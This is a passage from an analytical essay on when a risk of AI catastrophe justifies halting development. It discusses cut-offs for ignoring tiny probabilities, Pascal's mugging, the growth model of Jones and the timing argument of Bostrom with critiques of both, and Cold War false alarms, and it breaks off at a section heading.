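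*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists cut-offs that writers have proposed for ignoring small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which makes the St Petersburg game worth about $13. He based it on the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for a man of 47 and a man of 37. Buffon's example shows the main difficulty with cut-offs, which is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A man who faces a one-in-10,000 risk every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, and a reasonable person with a family would not ignore that.

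Regulators call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis", from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Fiksel, in *De Minimis Risk*, attributes part of the idea's appeal in the United States to laws on environmental and technological risk that often made absolute demands nobody could meet, or were too vague to guide an agency. This caused particular trouble over low-level risks. A common cut-off is one in a million over a lifetime, but *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) notes that some people have proposed one in 10,000. Others would ignore any artificial risk no larger than the natural risk of the same kind, much like the "asteroid test" for colliders. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that some natural risks, such as radon gas, are well worth reducing.

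Two philosophers have revived Bernoulli's idea of ignoring very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore them but need not. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argued that people should ignore them, whatever is at stake. His own cut-off is one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person can choose their own, within reason.

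### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed robber who claims to have magical powers and promises to reward Pascal tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal values the money at one happy day and puts the chance that the robber can and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The robber therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, gives him the wallet.

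Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, replaces the promise with a threat. A stranger says he will order a nuclear strike unless he gets the wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it and can do it, and the war would kill several billion people, then refusing results in several expected deaths. The German judges in the collider case were guarding against warnings like this one.

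Monton's cut-off of one in 2 quadrillion lets Bostrom's Pascal ignore the mugger, whose offer has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being genuine. It would not let him ignore a threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. A cut-off high enough to dismiss that threat would also dismiss a one-in-a-billion chance that a real machine will kill everyone. Kosonen doubts that any cut-off could rule out all the objectionable choices without also ruling out reasonable ones.

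Monton's argument for ignoring very small probabilities is that people live only once. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, illustrates it with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble that pays a million one time in 1,000 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose money. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, answers that people should consider the whole series of choices they face, and that over a long series nearly everyone would prefer to maximise expected value every time. Monton's argument seems weaker for a government, which makes thousands of decisions on behalf of millions of people. Where extinction is possible, considering the whole series favours more caution, because a single missed catastrophe would end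 the series.

### A chain of better and better gambles

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of handling tiny chances of enormous payoffs has an unwelcome consequence. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years at 0.998, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1%. Every swap looks like a great improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one-in-10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

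Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless. Such a person will give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a vast enough one. Someone is timid if they refuse a swap because no number of extra years could make up for a slightly lower chance. The only other option is to rank each ticket above the one before it but not rank the last above the first, which makes the ranking inconsistent.

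Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off is a form of timidity. Each swap offers a ticket for ten times as many years, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of winning. If the cut-off is one in a million, the person should accept the first 13,808 swaps and refuse the next, because the next ticket's chance is below the cut-off, so it counts as worthless. Capping the size of the loss is also timid.

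Hayden Wilkinson defended recklessness in 2022, under the name "fanaticism". According to Rethink Priorities, one of his premises, Minimal Tradeoffs, holds that a large enough increase in the stakes always makes up for some small proportional cut in the probability. For example, a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives is surely better than saving one life for certain. If such a trade is worth making at every level of probability, and rankings are consistent, then repeating it leads to preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certain smaller one. Anyone who stops trading at some probability has to explain why the next trade isn't worth making.

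Many philosophers take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats it as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better reply when they argue that recklessness itself violates principles at least as plausible as Wilkinson's. A reckless player who values money without limit should think the St Petersburg game is worth more than any prize it can pay. Whatever she wins, she should want to hand it back and play again, even though she knows she will feel the same about the next prize. So the fact that denying Minimal Tradeoffs sounds absurd isn't enough to show that it's true.

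This dispute is about unlimited stakes, but real dangers have limits. Suppose a disaster is certain to kill 1,000 people, and each step in a chain makes it ten times deadlier and 0.1% less likely. After seven steps it would kill more people than are now alive, and its probability would still be 99.3%. To reach small probabilities, each step has to cut the chance by much more. If each step divides it by five, then after 14 steps there is a one-in-6-billion chance of losing 10^17 lives, Adrian Kent's count of the lives at stake over the Earth's future. Anyone who thinks every step makes things worse should choose the certain loss of 1,000 people over this gamble. That conclusion is uncomfortable, but it is much less extreme than the devil's last ticket, and the gamble does have an expected loss of 16 million lives.

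### Ten thousand small steps

Suppose an AI programme consists of 10,000 steps, such as training runs and releases, and each has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. Each step's risk is well below a cut-off of one in a million, but the whole programme has about a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, or 8 million expected deaths.

The ordinary threshold rule gives the same answer for the whole programme as for a single step. Suppose, as before, that the programme's benefits are worth $1 trillion and everyone's lives $80 quadrillion. For the whole programme, K is 80,000 and the risk is about 80 times the threshold. A single step has a benefit of only $100 million, so K rises to 800 million and the threshold falls to about one in 800 million. The risk of the step is again about 80 times the threshold. The cut-off gives different answers in the two cases because it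 stays the same when the benefit shrinks.

The problem can also arise within a single decision. Martin Smith considers drilling into a wall in a district where one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. If the cut-off for ignoring a risk is one in 15,000, a householder who lists the two kinds separately can ignore both, since each has a chance of one in 20,000, but he can't if he lists them together. If he divides the outcomes finely enough, every one of them falls below the cut-off and is ignored.

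Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and neglects only the extremes, using the total chance of everything at least as bad as a given outcome, so blue and brown asbestos count together. But tail discounting can still lead to bizarre choices. In *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities*, Alexander Pruss (2023) imagines an offer where the chance of winning a penny is just above the cut-off and the chance of a year of torture is just below it. Someone who neglects the torture but not the penny should accept the offer.

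In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs argued that Nicholas Smith's proposal must either violate dominance or permit arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Dominance is the principle that people should choose one option over another if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in some cases. Lundgren and Stefánsson give an everyday example of a violation. An analyst compares two paints for a playground purely on health, and one might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that chance is below the cut-off, the analyst has to rank the paints as equal, though one is plainly safer. A tie-breaking rule would fix this case, but Pruss's offer shows that such a rule is not enough.

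Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances leads either to verdicts much like the reckless ones or to circular preferences, even if the cut-off varies with the context.

### Applying the cut-off to whole policies

The natural fix is to add the steps together first. This also fits how people think about ordinary risks. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, which suggests that they do not ignore them. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests instead that people wear seatbelts to reduce the overall risk from all their journeys, which is not tiny.

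Lundgren and Stefánsson think the repair leaves regulators with a dilemma. If they apply a cut-off locally, to one group or one product at a time, they may ignore risks that together make somebody's death nearly certain. If they apply it globally, they have to consider the whole population over time, including chemicals that people will introduce later, and nobody can do that. The risk analysts Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) responds to them.

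A regulator might do this roughly by setting a limit on the total risk from all AI releases over a decade and counting each release's risk toward it. But someone would then have to estimate every small risk, and the practical attraction of a cut-off was that it avoided this work. It is also unclear whether steps already taken should count. Ten steps of the programme above reach a total limit of one in a million. If past steps count, the developer must stop there, although the next step is no more dangerous than the first and the earlier risks can no longer hurt anyone. If they don't count, the developer can always take another step.

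The same difficulty arises when the steps belong to different people. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many people each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If a billion systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance and all were fired, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But if everyone ignores their own tiny chance, nobody fires. Kosonen considers having each person ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. What each person should do would then depend on the choices of strangers, even strangers they can't influence. A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, asks why anyone should care about the group's chance when they control only their own.

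Cut-offs can also make a person change their mind for no good reason. Suppose a developer agrees to run an experiment only if some event with a 5% chance occurs, and the experiment has a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster. Beforehand, the overall risk is one in 2 million, which is below the developer's cut-off, so it ignores the risk and signs up. If the event occurs, the risk rises to one in 100,000, which is above the cut-off. The developer may then want to pay to get out, even though it has learned only that a condition it had planned for has been met. Kosonen regards such losses as perhaps the hardest problem for cut-offs.

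### Should a larger claim get a lower prior?

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal at first thinks the robber is less likely to keep a larger promise. He gives the robber perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. If his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the robber gains nothing by promising more. Pascal loses his wallet because he later assigns the same probability to every promise, however large.

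The expected loss can stay finite without a probability cut-off or a ceiling on losses if the probability of a disaster falls fast enough as the number of deaths rises. If each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster ten times less probable, disasters that kill thousands add as much to the expected loss as those that kill tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands, and the total is infinite if there is no largest disaster. (The St Petersburg game has this form, because each doubling of the prize halves its chance.) If each tenfold rise makes a disaster 20 times less probable, each range adds half as much as the one before, and the total is only twice the first. The total is finite for any fixed factor greater than ten.

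How fast the probability of a claimed disaster should fall as its size grows depends on where the estimate of its size comes from. A stranger can say "a trillion" as easily as "a million", so the larger claim needs more support. But vacuum decay, if it can happen at all, would destroy everything it reaches, so the size of the disaster is no extra reason to doubt it.

A strict penalty can also make it impossible to warn people of real threats. Someone who gave any threat to 8 billion people a prior of one in 8 billion would need evidence about 80 million times as likely if the threat were real as if it were not before giving it even a 1% chance. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders did have the power to kill hundreds of millions of people, and a modest amount of evidence was enough to establish this.

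Rethink Priorities makes a related case for rounding some small probabilities down to zero. It distinguishes a known chance, such as a missile's measured one-in-a-billion success rate, from a credence that only expresses doubt about how the world works. Evidence is usually too coarse to tell a credence of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so a person may be entitled to treat both as zero. This supports setting the cut-off at the point where evidence can no longer distinguish between probabilities. But it is a poor reason to round down to zero when the stakes are high, because a developer who knows only that a risk is below one in a million can't rule out one in 2 million. The chance that a safety argument is flawed also tends to raise such estimates.

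### A few per cent is not a tiny chance

Most of these arguments have little bearing on AI risk at the probabilities many researchers give it. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates may be badly wrong, but 5% is 500 times Buffon's cut-off, which is the highest anyone has seriously proposed. A 5% risk also doesn't need astronomical stakes to matter, because the break-even cost ratio is only 19. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the risk as a Pascal's mugging, and anyone who rejects the estimate has to argue that it is too high.

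The survey, however, asked about AI as a whole, not any one model. If 1,000 releases shared a 5% risk equally, each would carry a risk of about one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's cut-off. A developer who applied that cut-off to each release separately could ignore all of them, so the splitting problem matters even when the total risk is a few per cent. The share that one person can influence is smaller still. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a free pint because everyday acts have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. A drinker can reasonably refuse him without doubting that the overall risk is serious.

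Very small probabilities matter when a developer with a very high K tries to clear a model. At a K of 800 billion, a developer who starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe has to bring it down to about one in 800 billion, which is below every proposed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities except Monton's. A developer who stopped at one in a million would avoid an impossible amount of testing but would accept 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

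## What changes when the benefits of going ahead are counted?

In an earlier example, K was 80,000, which is the value of 8 billion lives at $10 million each divided by $1 trillion in benefits. But $1 trillion is only $125 per person. If safe AI would cure most diseases or make everyone many times richer, halting it would forfeit far more than that, and K would be much lower.

Forgone benefits are part of the cost of a false alarm, so they change K without changing the rule. Suppose the future is worth V₀ if the world halts AI, V₁ if it goes ahead and AI is safe, and nothing if AI kills everyone. A miss then costs V₀, because halting would have saved that much. A false alarm costs V₁ − V₀, the improvement that halting gave up. This gives

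K = V₀/(V₁ − V₀)

p* = 1 − V₀/V₁

The threshold is about 1% if safe AI would make the future 1% better (K = 100), 50% if it would make the future twice as good (K = 1), and 90% if it would make the future ten times as good (K = 1/9). The number of lives at stake does not affect the threshold when everyone shares equally in the improvement, because doubling the population doubles both V₀ and V₁.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

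Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches the same formula from a model of economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). In the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, there is a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. If people survive, their consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%.

To compare the two futures, Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year and gives later years less weight. He uses the same power utility function as Weitzman. If the utility parameter is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. He sets the value of being alive using American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption.

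When the parameter is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 units for each person now alive, where one unit is the value of a year's consumption today. The future with safe AI is worth about 342. A miss therefore loses 325 units and a false alarm forgoes about 17, so K is about 19 and the threshold is 4.9%. The table gives Jones's thresholds for three values of the parameter, with the implied K in brackets.

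| Utility parameter | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% (1.9) | 57% (0.75) | 93% (0.07) |
| 2 | 4.9% (19) | 29% (2.4) | 7.1% (13) |
| 3 | 1.9% (52) | 26.5% (2.8) | 2.6% (38) |

The blog post *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model* puts the parameter, as researchers measure it in real people, at around 1.5. Jones's formula then gives a threshold of about 10% for growth alone, or a K of about 9. Whether the 5% or 10% risk from the 2023 survey of AI researchers justifies halting therefore depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption, which tests of AI models can't measure.

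### Why extra wealth justifies so little risk

When the utility parameter is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. At a parameter of 2, the limit is 350 units. Ordinary growth of 2% a year already brings welfare to 325, so even infinite consumption could add only 25. In the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones says that people need more years to enjoy their already high living standards, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

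A ceiling on gains therefore limits the cost of a false alarm and keeps K high, which is the opposite of what a ceiling on losses does. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses parameters above 1.

He also considers a society that can run a risky AI for some years and then switch it off. Each extra year of running it adds 10% to everyone's consumption from then on. The loss from extinction equals six times their consumption over the same period, so K is 60, and the AI is worth running only if the yearly risk is below about 1.6%. Society should therefore start running the AI if the risk is 1% a year, but never switch it on if the risk is 2%.

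As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption, so K rises. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when K reaches about 100. With logarithmic utility, K takes 40 years to reach that level, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a utility parameter of 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

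By the same reasoning, people today have different thresholds. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer countries may be more willing to take the gamble. He also suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may mind risk less than most people do.

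### Longer lives

The threshold rises sharply if AI also makes people live longer. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a parameter of 2, the future with safe AI is then worth about 458 units instead of 342. The loss from a false alarm rises from 17 to 133, and K falls from 19 to 2.4.

Extra years of life have this effect because their value isn't capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. Avoiding death from cancer and avoiding death from AI both give a person more years of life, so from an individual's standpoint only the total risk of death matters.

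Part of the increase, however, comes from having more people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and he counts the additional people as a benefit. *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model* shows how much the acceptable risk depends on how those people are valued. It supposes that AI makes consumption unlimited and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If a population twice as large is twice as valuable, the acceptable risk is 52%. If value rises only with the logarithm of population, the acceptable risk is 36%, and with a more sharply curved function it is 8%. The corresponding values of K are about 0.9, 1.8 and 11.5.

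### Giving the distant future more weight

Jones's main results use an effective discount rate of 2% a year, after allowing for births and deaths. Lowering this rate makes later generations count for more. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk then falls towards zero. For unlimited consumption and a parameter of 2, his formula gives a threshold of 7.1% at a discount rate of 2%, 0.7% at a rate of 0.1%, and 0.07% at a rate of 0.01%. K rises from 13 to 146 and then to about 1,400.

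This happens because ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the ceiling. AI only gets them there sooner, and at a parameter of 2 that head start is never worth more than 50 units. Extinction also eliminates every later year, and the total value of those years grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

If AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect. In Jones's example, the threshold rises to 91%, which implies a K of about 0.1, and it approaches 100% as the discount rate falls further. Lower mortality benefits every later generation and, because the birth rate stays the same, makes the population grow faster forever. The value of the future with AI therefore becomes infinite, while the value of the future without it stays finite.

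Jones offers a second example to show that accepting an enormous risk can make sense even without faster population growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles how long they live, and nobody discounts the future. Society should then accept a risk of up to 50%, or a K of 1. A threshold close to 100%, however, does require the population to keep growing faster.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that Jones leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so overvalues options that risk it. This is partly unfair, since Jones does count future generations and considers what happens when they count almost as much as people alive today. His results suggest that whether the risk is worth taking depends both on the size of the future and on whether AI would improve all of it or only the beginning.

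### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) arrives at a far higher threshold for AI that far surpasses people by counting years of life instead of consumption. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares building such AI to risky surgery for a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics have used.

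His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases the average remaining lifespan when

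(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

In this model, going ahead is the better choice whenever p, the probability of catastrophe, is below 97%. Wrongly going ahead loses 40 years of life per person, and wrongly halting loses 1,360, about 34 times as many. K, the ratio of the first loss to the second, is therefore about 0.03. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, K is 2 and the threshold is 33%.

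The result depends a good deal on how much people value distant years. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future, and calls 3% a year a medium rate. At that rate, his formulas give a threshold of about 44%, or a K of about 1.3, for the choice between launching now and never launching, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they add little.

Bostrom restricts the calculation to people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to delay it could backfire. He has told critics that, all things considered, he would not endorse this way of valuing the future, though it may be part of a better view.

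### Are the benefits real?

Bostrom's 97% assumes that superintelligence will certainly lengthen everyone's life if it doesn't kill them. Suppose instead that a safe superintelligence has only some chance of doing so, and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged.

| Chance that safe superintelligence brings 1,400-year lives | Average gain in years | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,360 | 0.03 | 97% |
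| 10% | 136 | 0.29 | 77% |
| 1% | 13.6 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 29 | 3.3% |

K rises proportionally as the benefit becomes less likely. Even so, someone who thinks the promised lifespans have only a 1% chance of being achieved should apparently accept a 25% risk of death to pursue them. This resembles Pascal's mugging. Anyone who ignores small probabilities of disaster, or caps how bad a disaster can be, should treat small probabilities of enormous benefits the same way.

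The same figures apply if the treatment is certain to work but only some people get it. If one person in ten gets it, the average gain is again 136 years and K is 0.29. But the other nine in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit.

The threshold also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine had an even chance of giving everyone now alive the same 1,400 years, a miss would lose 720 years of life on average and a false alarm 680. K would be slightly above 1, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom says that a medical breakthrough would justify waiting longer, but he sets the chance of one to zero in his basic calculation.

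Jones and Bostrom both consider AI as a whole. The threshold for one release is much lower, as it was for one step of the 10,000-step programme. A release that gives a thousandth of the gain in Jones's 4.9% example has a K of about 19,500.

### Does halting forgo the benefits or delay them?

Bostrom's 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. But a halt may last only until the developer has made the system safe, in which case a false alarm does much less harm.

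In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year without superintelligence. If the system is already safe, halting for a year shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 years, mostly because some people die before they can benefit. If the system is deadly and a year's work would make it safe, halting adds about 1,366 years. K, the ratio of the second figure to the first, is about 41, so a one-year halt is worthwhile when the probability that the system is deadly exceeds 2.4%. For a ten-year halt, K is about 3.7 and the threshold is 21%.

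These figures use the same lifespans as the 97% and count only people alive today. The threshold drops so far because most people survive the wait and still get the benefit. If the year's work would remove only half of the danger, the danger would have to be about twice as high to justify the halt. (Bostrom's own models of when to launch, in which the risk declines gradually, usually recommend short delays.)

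A delay would still harm the people who die during it. Around 200 million people would die during a one-year halt in Bostrom's model, compared with about 62 million at his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The model's number is higher because he gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, which overstates the harm of delay for a population in which most people are young. With the lower number, a year's delay would do roughly a third as much harm, and the threshold would be below 1%.

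### Consent and distribution

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want, such as the good of future generations, which many people care about. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000.

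That is a guess, not a survey result. But a person who refuses a 1% risk is acting as if K were at least 99, more than 3,000 times the value in Bostrom's model. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that such people have not thought carefully about what they would gain. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject accepting a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to give them very long lives.

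Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be "tantamount to a blanket prohibition", and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This demand concerns who may set K, so no estimate of the benefits can satisfy it. But people dying now have not consented to a halt either, and a halt could take away their only chance of a cure.

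Bostrom discusses how people's interests differ. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By his formula, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 25%. K is 0.25 for the first person and 3 for the second, but the same decision applies to both. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, would make the interests of the old, sick and poor count for more, which favours an earlier launch.

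Bostrom considers the opposing view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the young have much to lose and the gain from longer lives is small, so K rises. He rejects this view because people may tire of life at 80 only when they are ill or lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

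Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his formula could also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch, which raises a more basic difficulty. By that formula, a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years of life would just break even. It would kill nearly 7.8 billion of the 8 billion people alive. Hardly anyone would approve of that, even though each person's chances are the same as in the original gamble and humanity would survive.

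Adrian Kent made a similar point about the collider with his comparison to 120 certain deaths. Jones raises it about his own model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which could lower his thresholds.

Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom has left himself a way to deny responsibility for how people use the result. Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one view implies, while policymakers may read the paper as advice. Bostrom does state in his abstract that he considers only existing people. But he also writes there that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a reader who remembers only that phrase will think he has shown much more than he has.

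### Who counts?

Philosophers call Bostrom's restriction to existing people a person-affecting view. On such views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. A well-known objection is the non-identity problem. Suppose a policy leads to the birth of people with barely good lives, instead of different people who would have had wonderful ones. The policy harms nobody, since the people born would otherwise never have existed, but it still seems wrong. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* reports that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection. A growing number now accept the conclusion that such a policy isn't wrong, and others have built versions of the view that avoid that conclusion. Bostrom's restriction is therefore a respectable but controversial position.

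Including future generations can raise K from 0.03 to about 735,000, depending on whether they also benefit from superintelligence. Kent's estimate of 10^17 future lives of 100 years each amounts to a billion years of life for every person now alive. If superintelligence lengthened only the lives of people alive today, a miss would lose those billion years and a false alarm would still lose 1,360, which gives the higher figure. But if it improved every later generation's life in the same proportion as ours, K would still be 0.03, because the additional lives would multiply both losses by the same factor.

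For anyone who cares about future generations, it therefore matters a great deal whether a halt would ever end. Suppose safe superintelligence would make each year of a billion-year future twice as good. If a halt lasts for a century and removes the danger, we lose only a hundred years of that improvement in a false alarm, but the whole future in a miss, so K is about 20 million. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

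A small chance that the halt becomes permanent matters much more than the century's delay. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a ban that nobody lifts. If there is a 1% chance of this, the expected loss from a false alarm is 1% of the improvement to the entire future, and K falls from 20 million to about 200. The threshold rises from one in 20 million to about 0.5%. If the halt is certain to be permanent, K is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

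Very large benefits can therefore offset the loss of everyone's life, but they are mainly a reason to oppose a permanent halt. On Bostrom's figures for people now alive, the danger must exceed 97% to justify a permanent halt, but only 2.4% to justify a one-year halt that removes the danger. If future generations also count, the threshold is about 0.5% even with a 1% chance of a permanent ban. Someone who puts the danger at 5% could therefore support a temporary halt whether or not future generations count, if the delay would make the system safe.

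## What if false alarms cost more than they seem to?

A false alarm does harm beyond the loss of wealth or medicine if halting can itself cause a catastrophe, or if frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Either effect can keep the danger threshold well above zero, even when the danger is extinction.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers watched for incoming missiles, and each side could launch its own missiles before the enemy's landed. An officer who mistook a false warning for a real one could start a nuclear war.

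Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an airborne command post took off. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's systems had registered a launch drill as a real attack.

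Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the false alarm did not look like a local fault because the warning appeared on more than one screen. But the system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum to the president published by the National Security Archive. Seeing the same attack at several centres was therefore no better evidence than seeing it at one, just as repeated safety tests add little when they share a flaw.

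Kimball counts three more American malfunctions within months. A month before the November alarm, a radar in Oregon had also registered a space object as a missile launched from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive. During one alarm, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he learned that it was false. (Kimball dates the call to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979.)

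In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. He was right, and the cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. But the same reasoning would have made the American false alarm of 1979 look real, because that one showed a large attack.

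Launching on a false warning would have been at least as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. If the two errors were equally bad, K was 1, and an officer should have launched only if the attack was more likely real than not. But launching would not have stopped missiles already in the air. If it would have prevented only a tenth of the harm from a real attack, K was 0.1, and the threshold rose to a 91% probability that the attack was real.

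An alarm alone could not provide that much confidence. Suppose that a real attack would come once a century and that false alarms come four times a year, roughly the American rate at the time. Only about one alarm in 400 would then be real, which is far too few to justify launching but enough to justify a minor precaution with a K of 1,000. In 1980, false alarms led bomber crews to start their engines, which they could easily switch off. Time describes a memo in which the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that misleading warnings would recur, but that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data.

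### Comparing the risks on both sides

Suppose that going ahead has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. Halting would prevent that catastrophe but has a probability a of causing another, equally bad one. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and F is the ordinary cost of a needless halt, halting has the lower expected loss when, approximately,

p > a + F/L

As L grows, F/L shrinks towards zero, but a stays the same because the larger loss applies equally to the catastrophes that halting prevents and those it causes. The threshold therefore cannot fall below a. When L is very large, the decision-maker should halt if doing so lowers the overall probability of catastrophe.

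The table uses the earlier figures of $1 trillion for F and $80 quadrillion for the lives of everyone now alive. The last column multiplies the lives at stake by ten million to include future generations.

| Chance that halting causes extinction | Threshold, people now alive | Threshold, with future generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in a million |
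| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A disaster smaller than extinction raises the threshold much less. Suppose halting has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, or $1 trillion at $10 million a life. This only doubles F, and so doubles the threshold to 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 400 billion. A one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would raise the first threshold about 80-fold and the second about 800-million-fold.

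The decision-maker has to estimate *a* from evidence, just as they do *p*. A story about how halting might backfire is not enough, for the same reason Manson's imagined catastrophes were not.

### How halting AI could backfire

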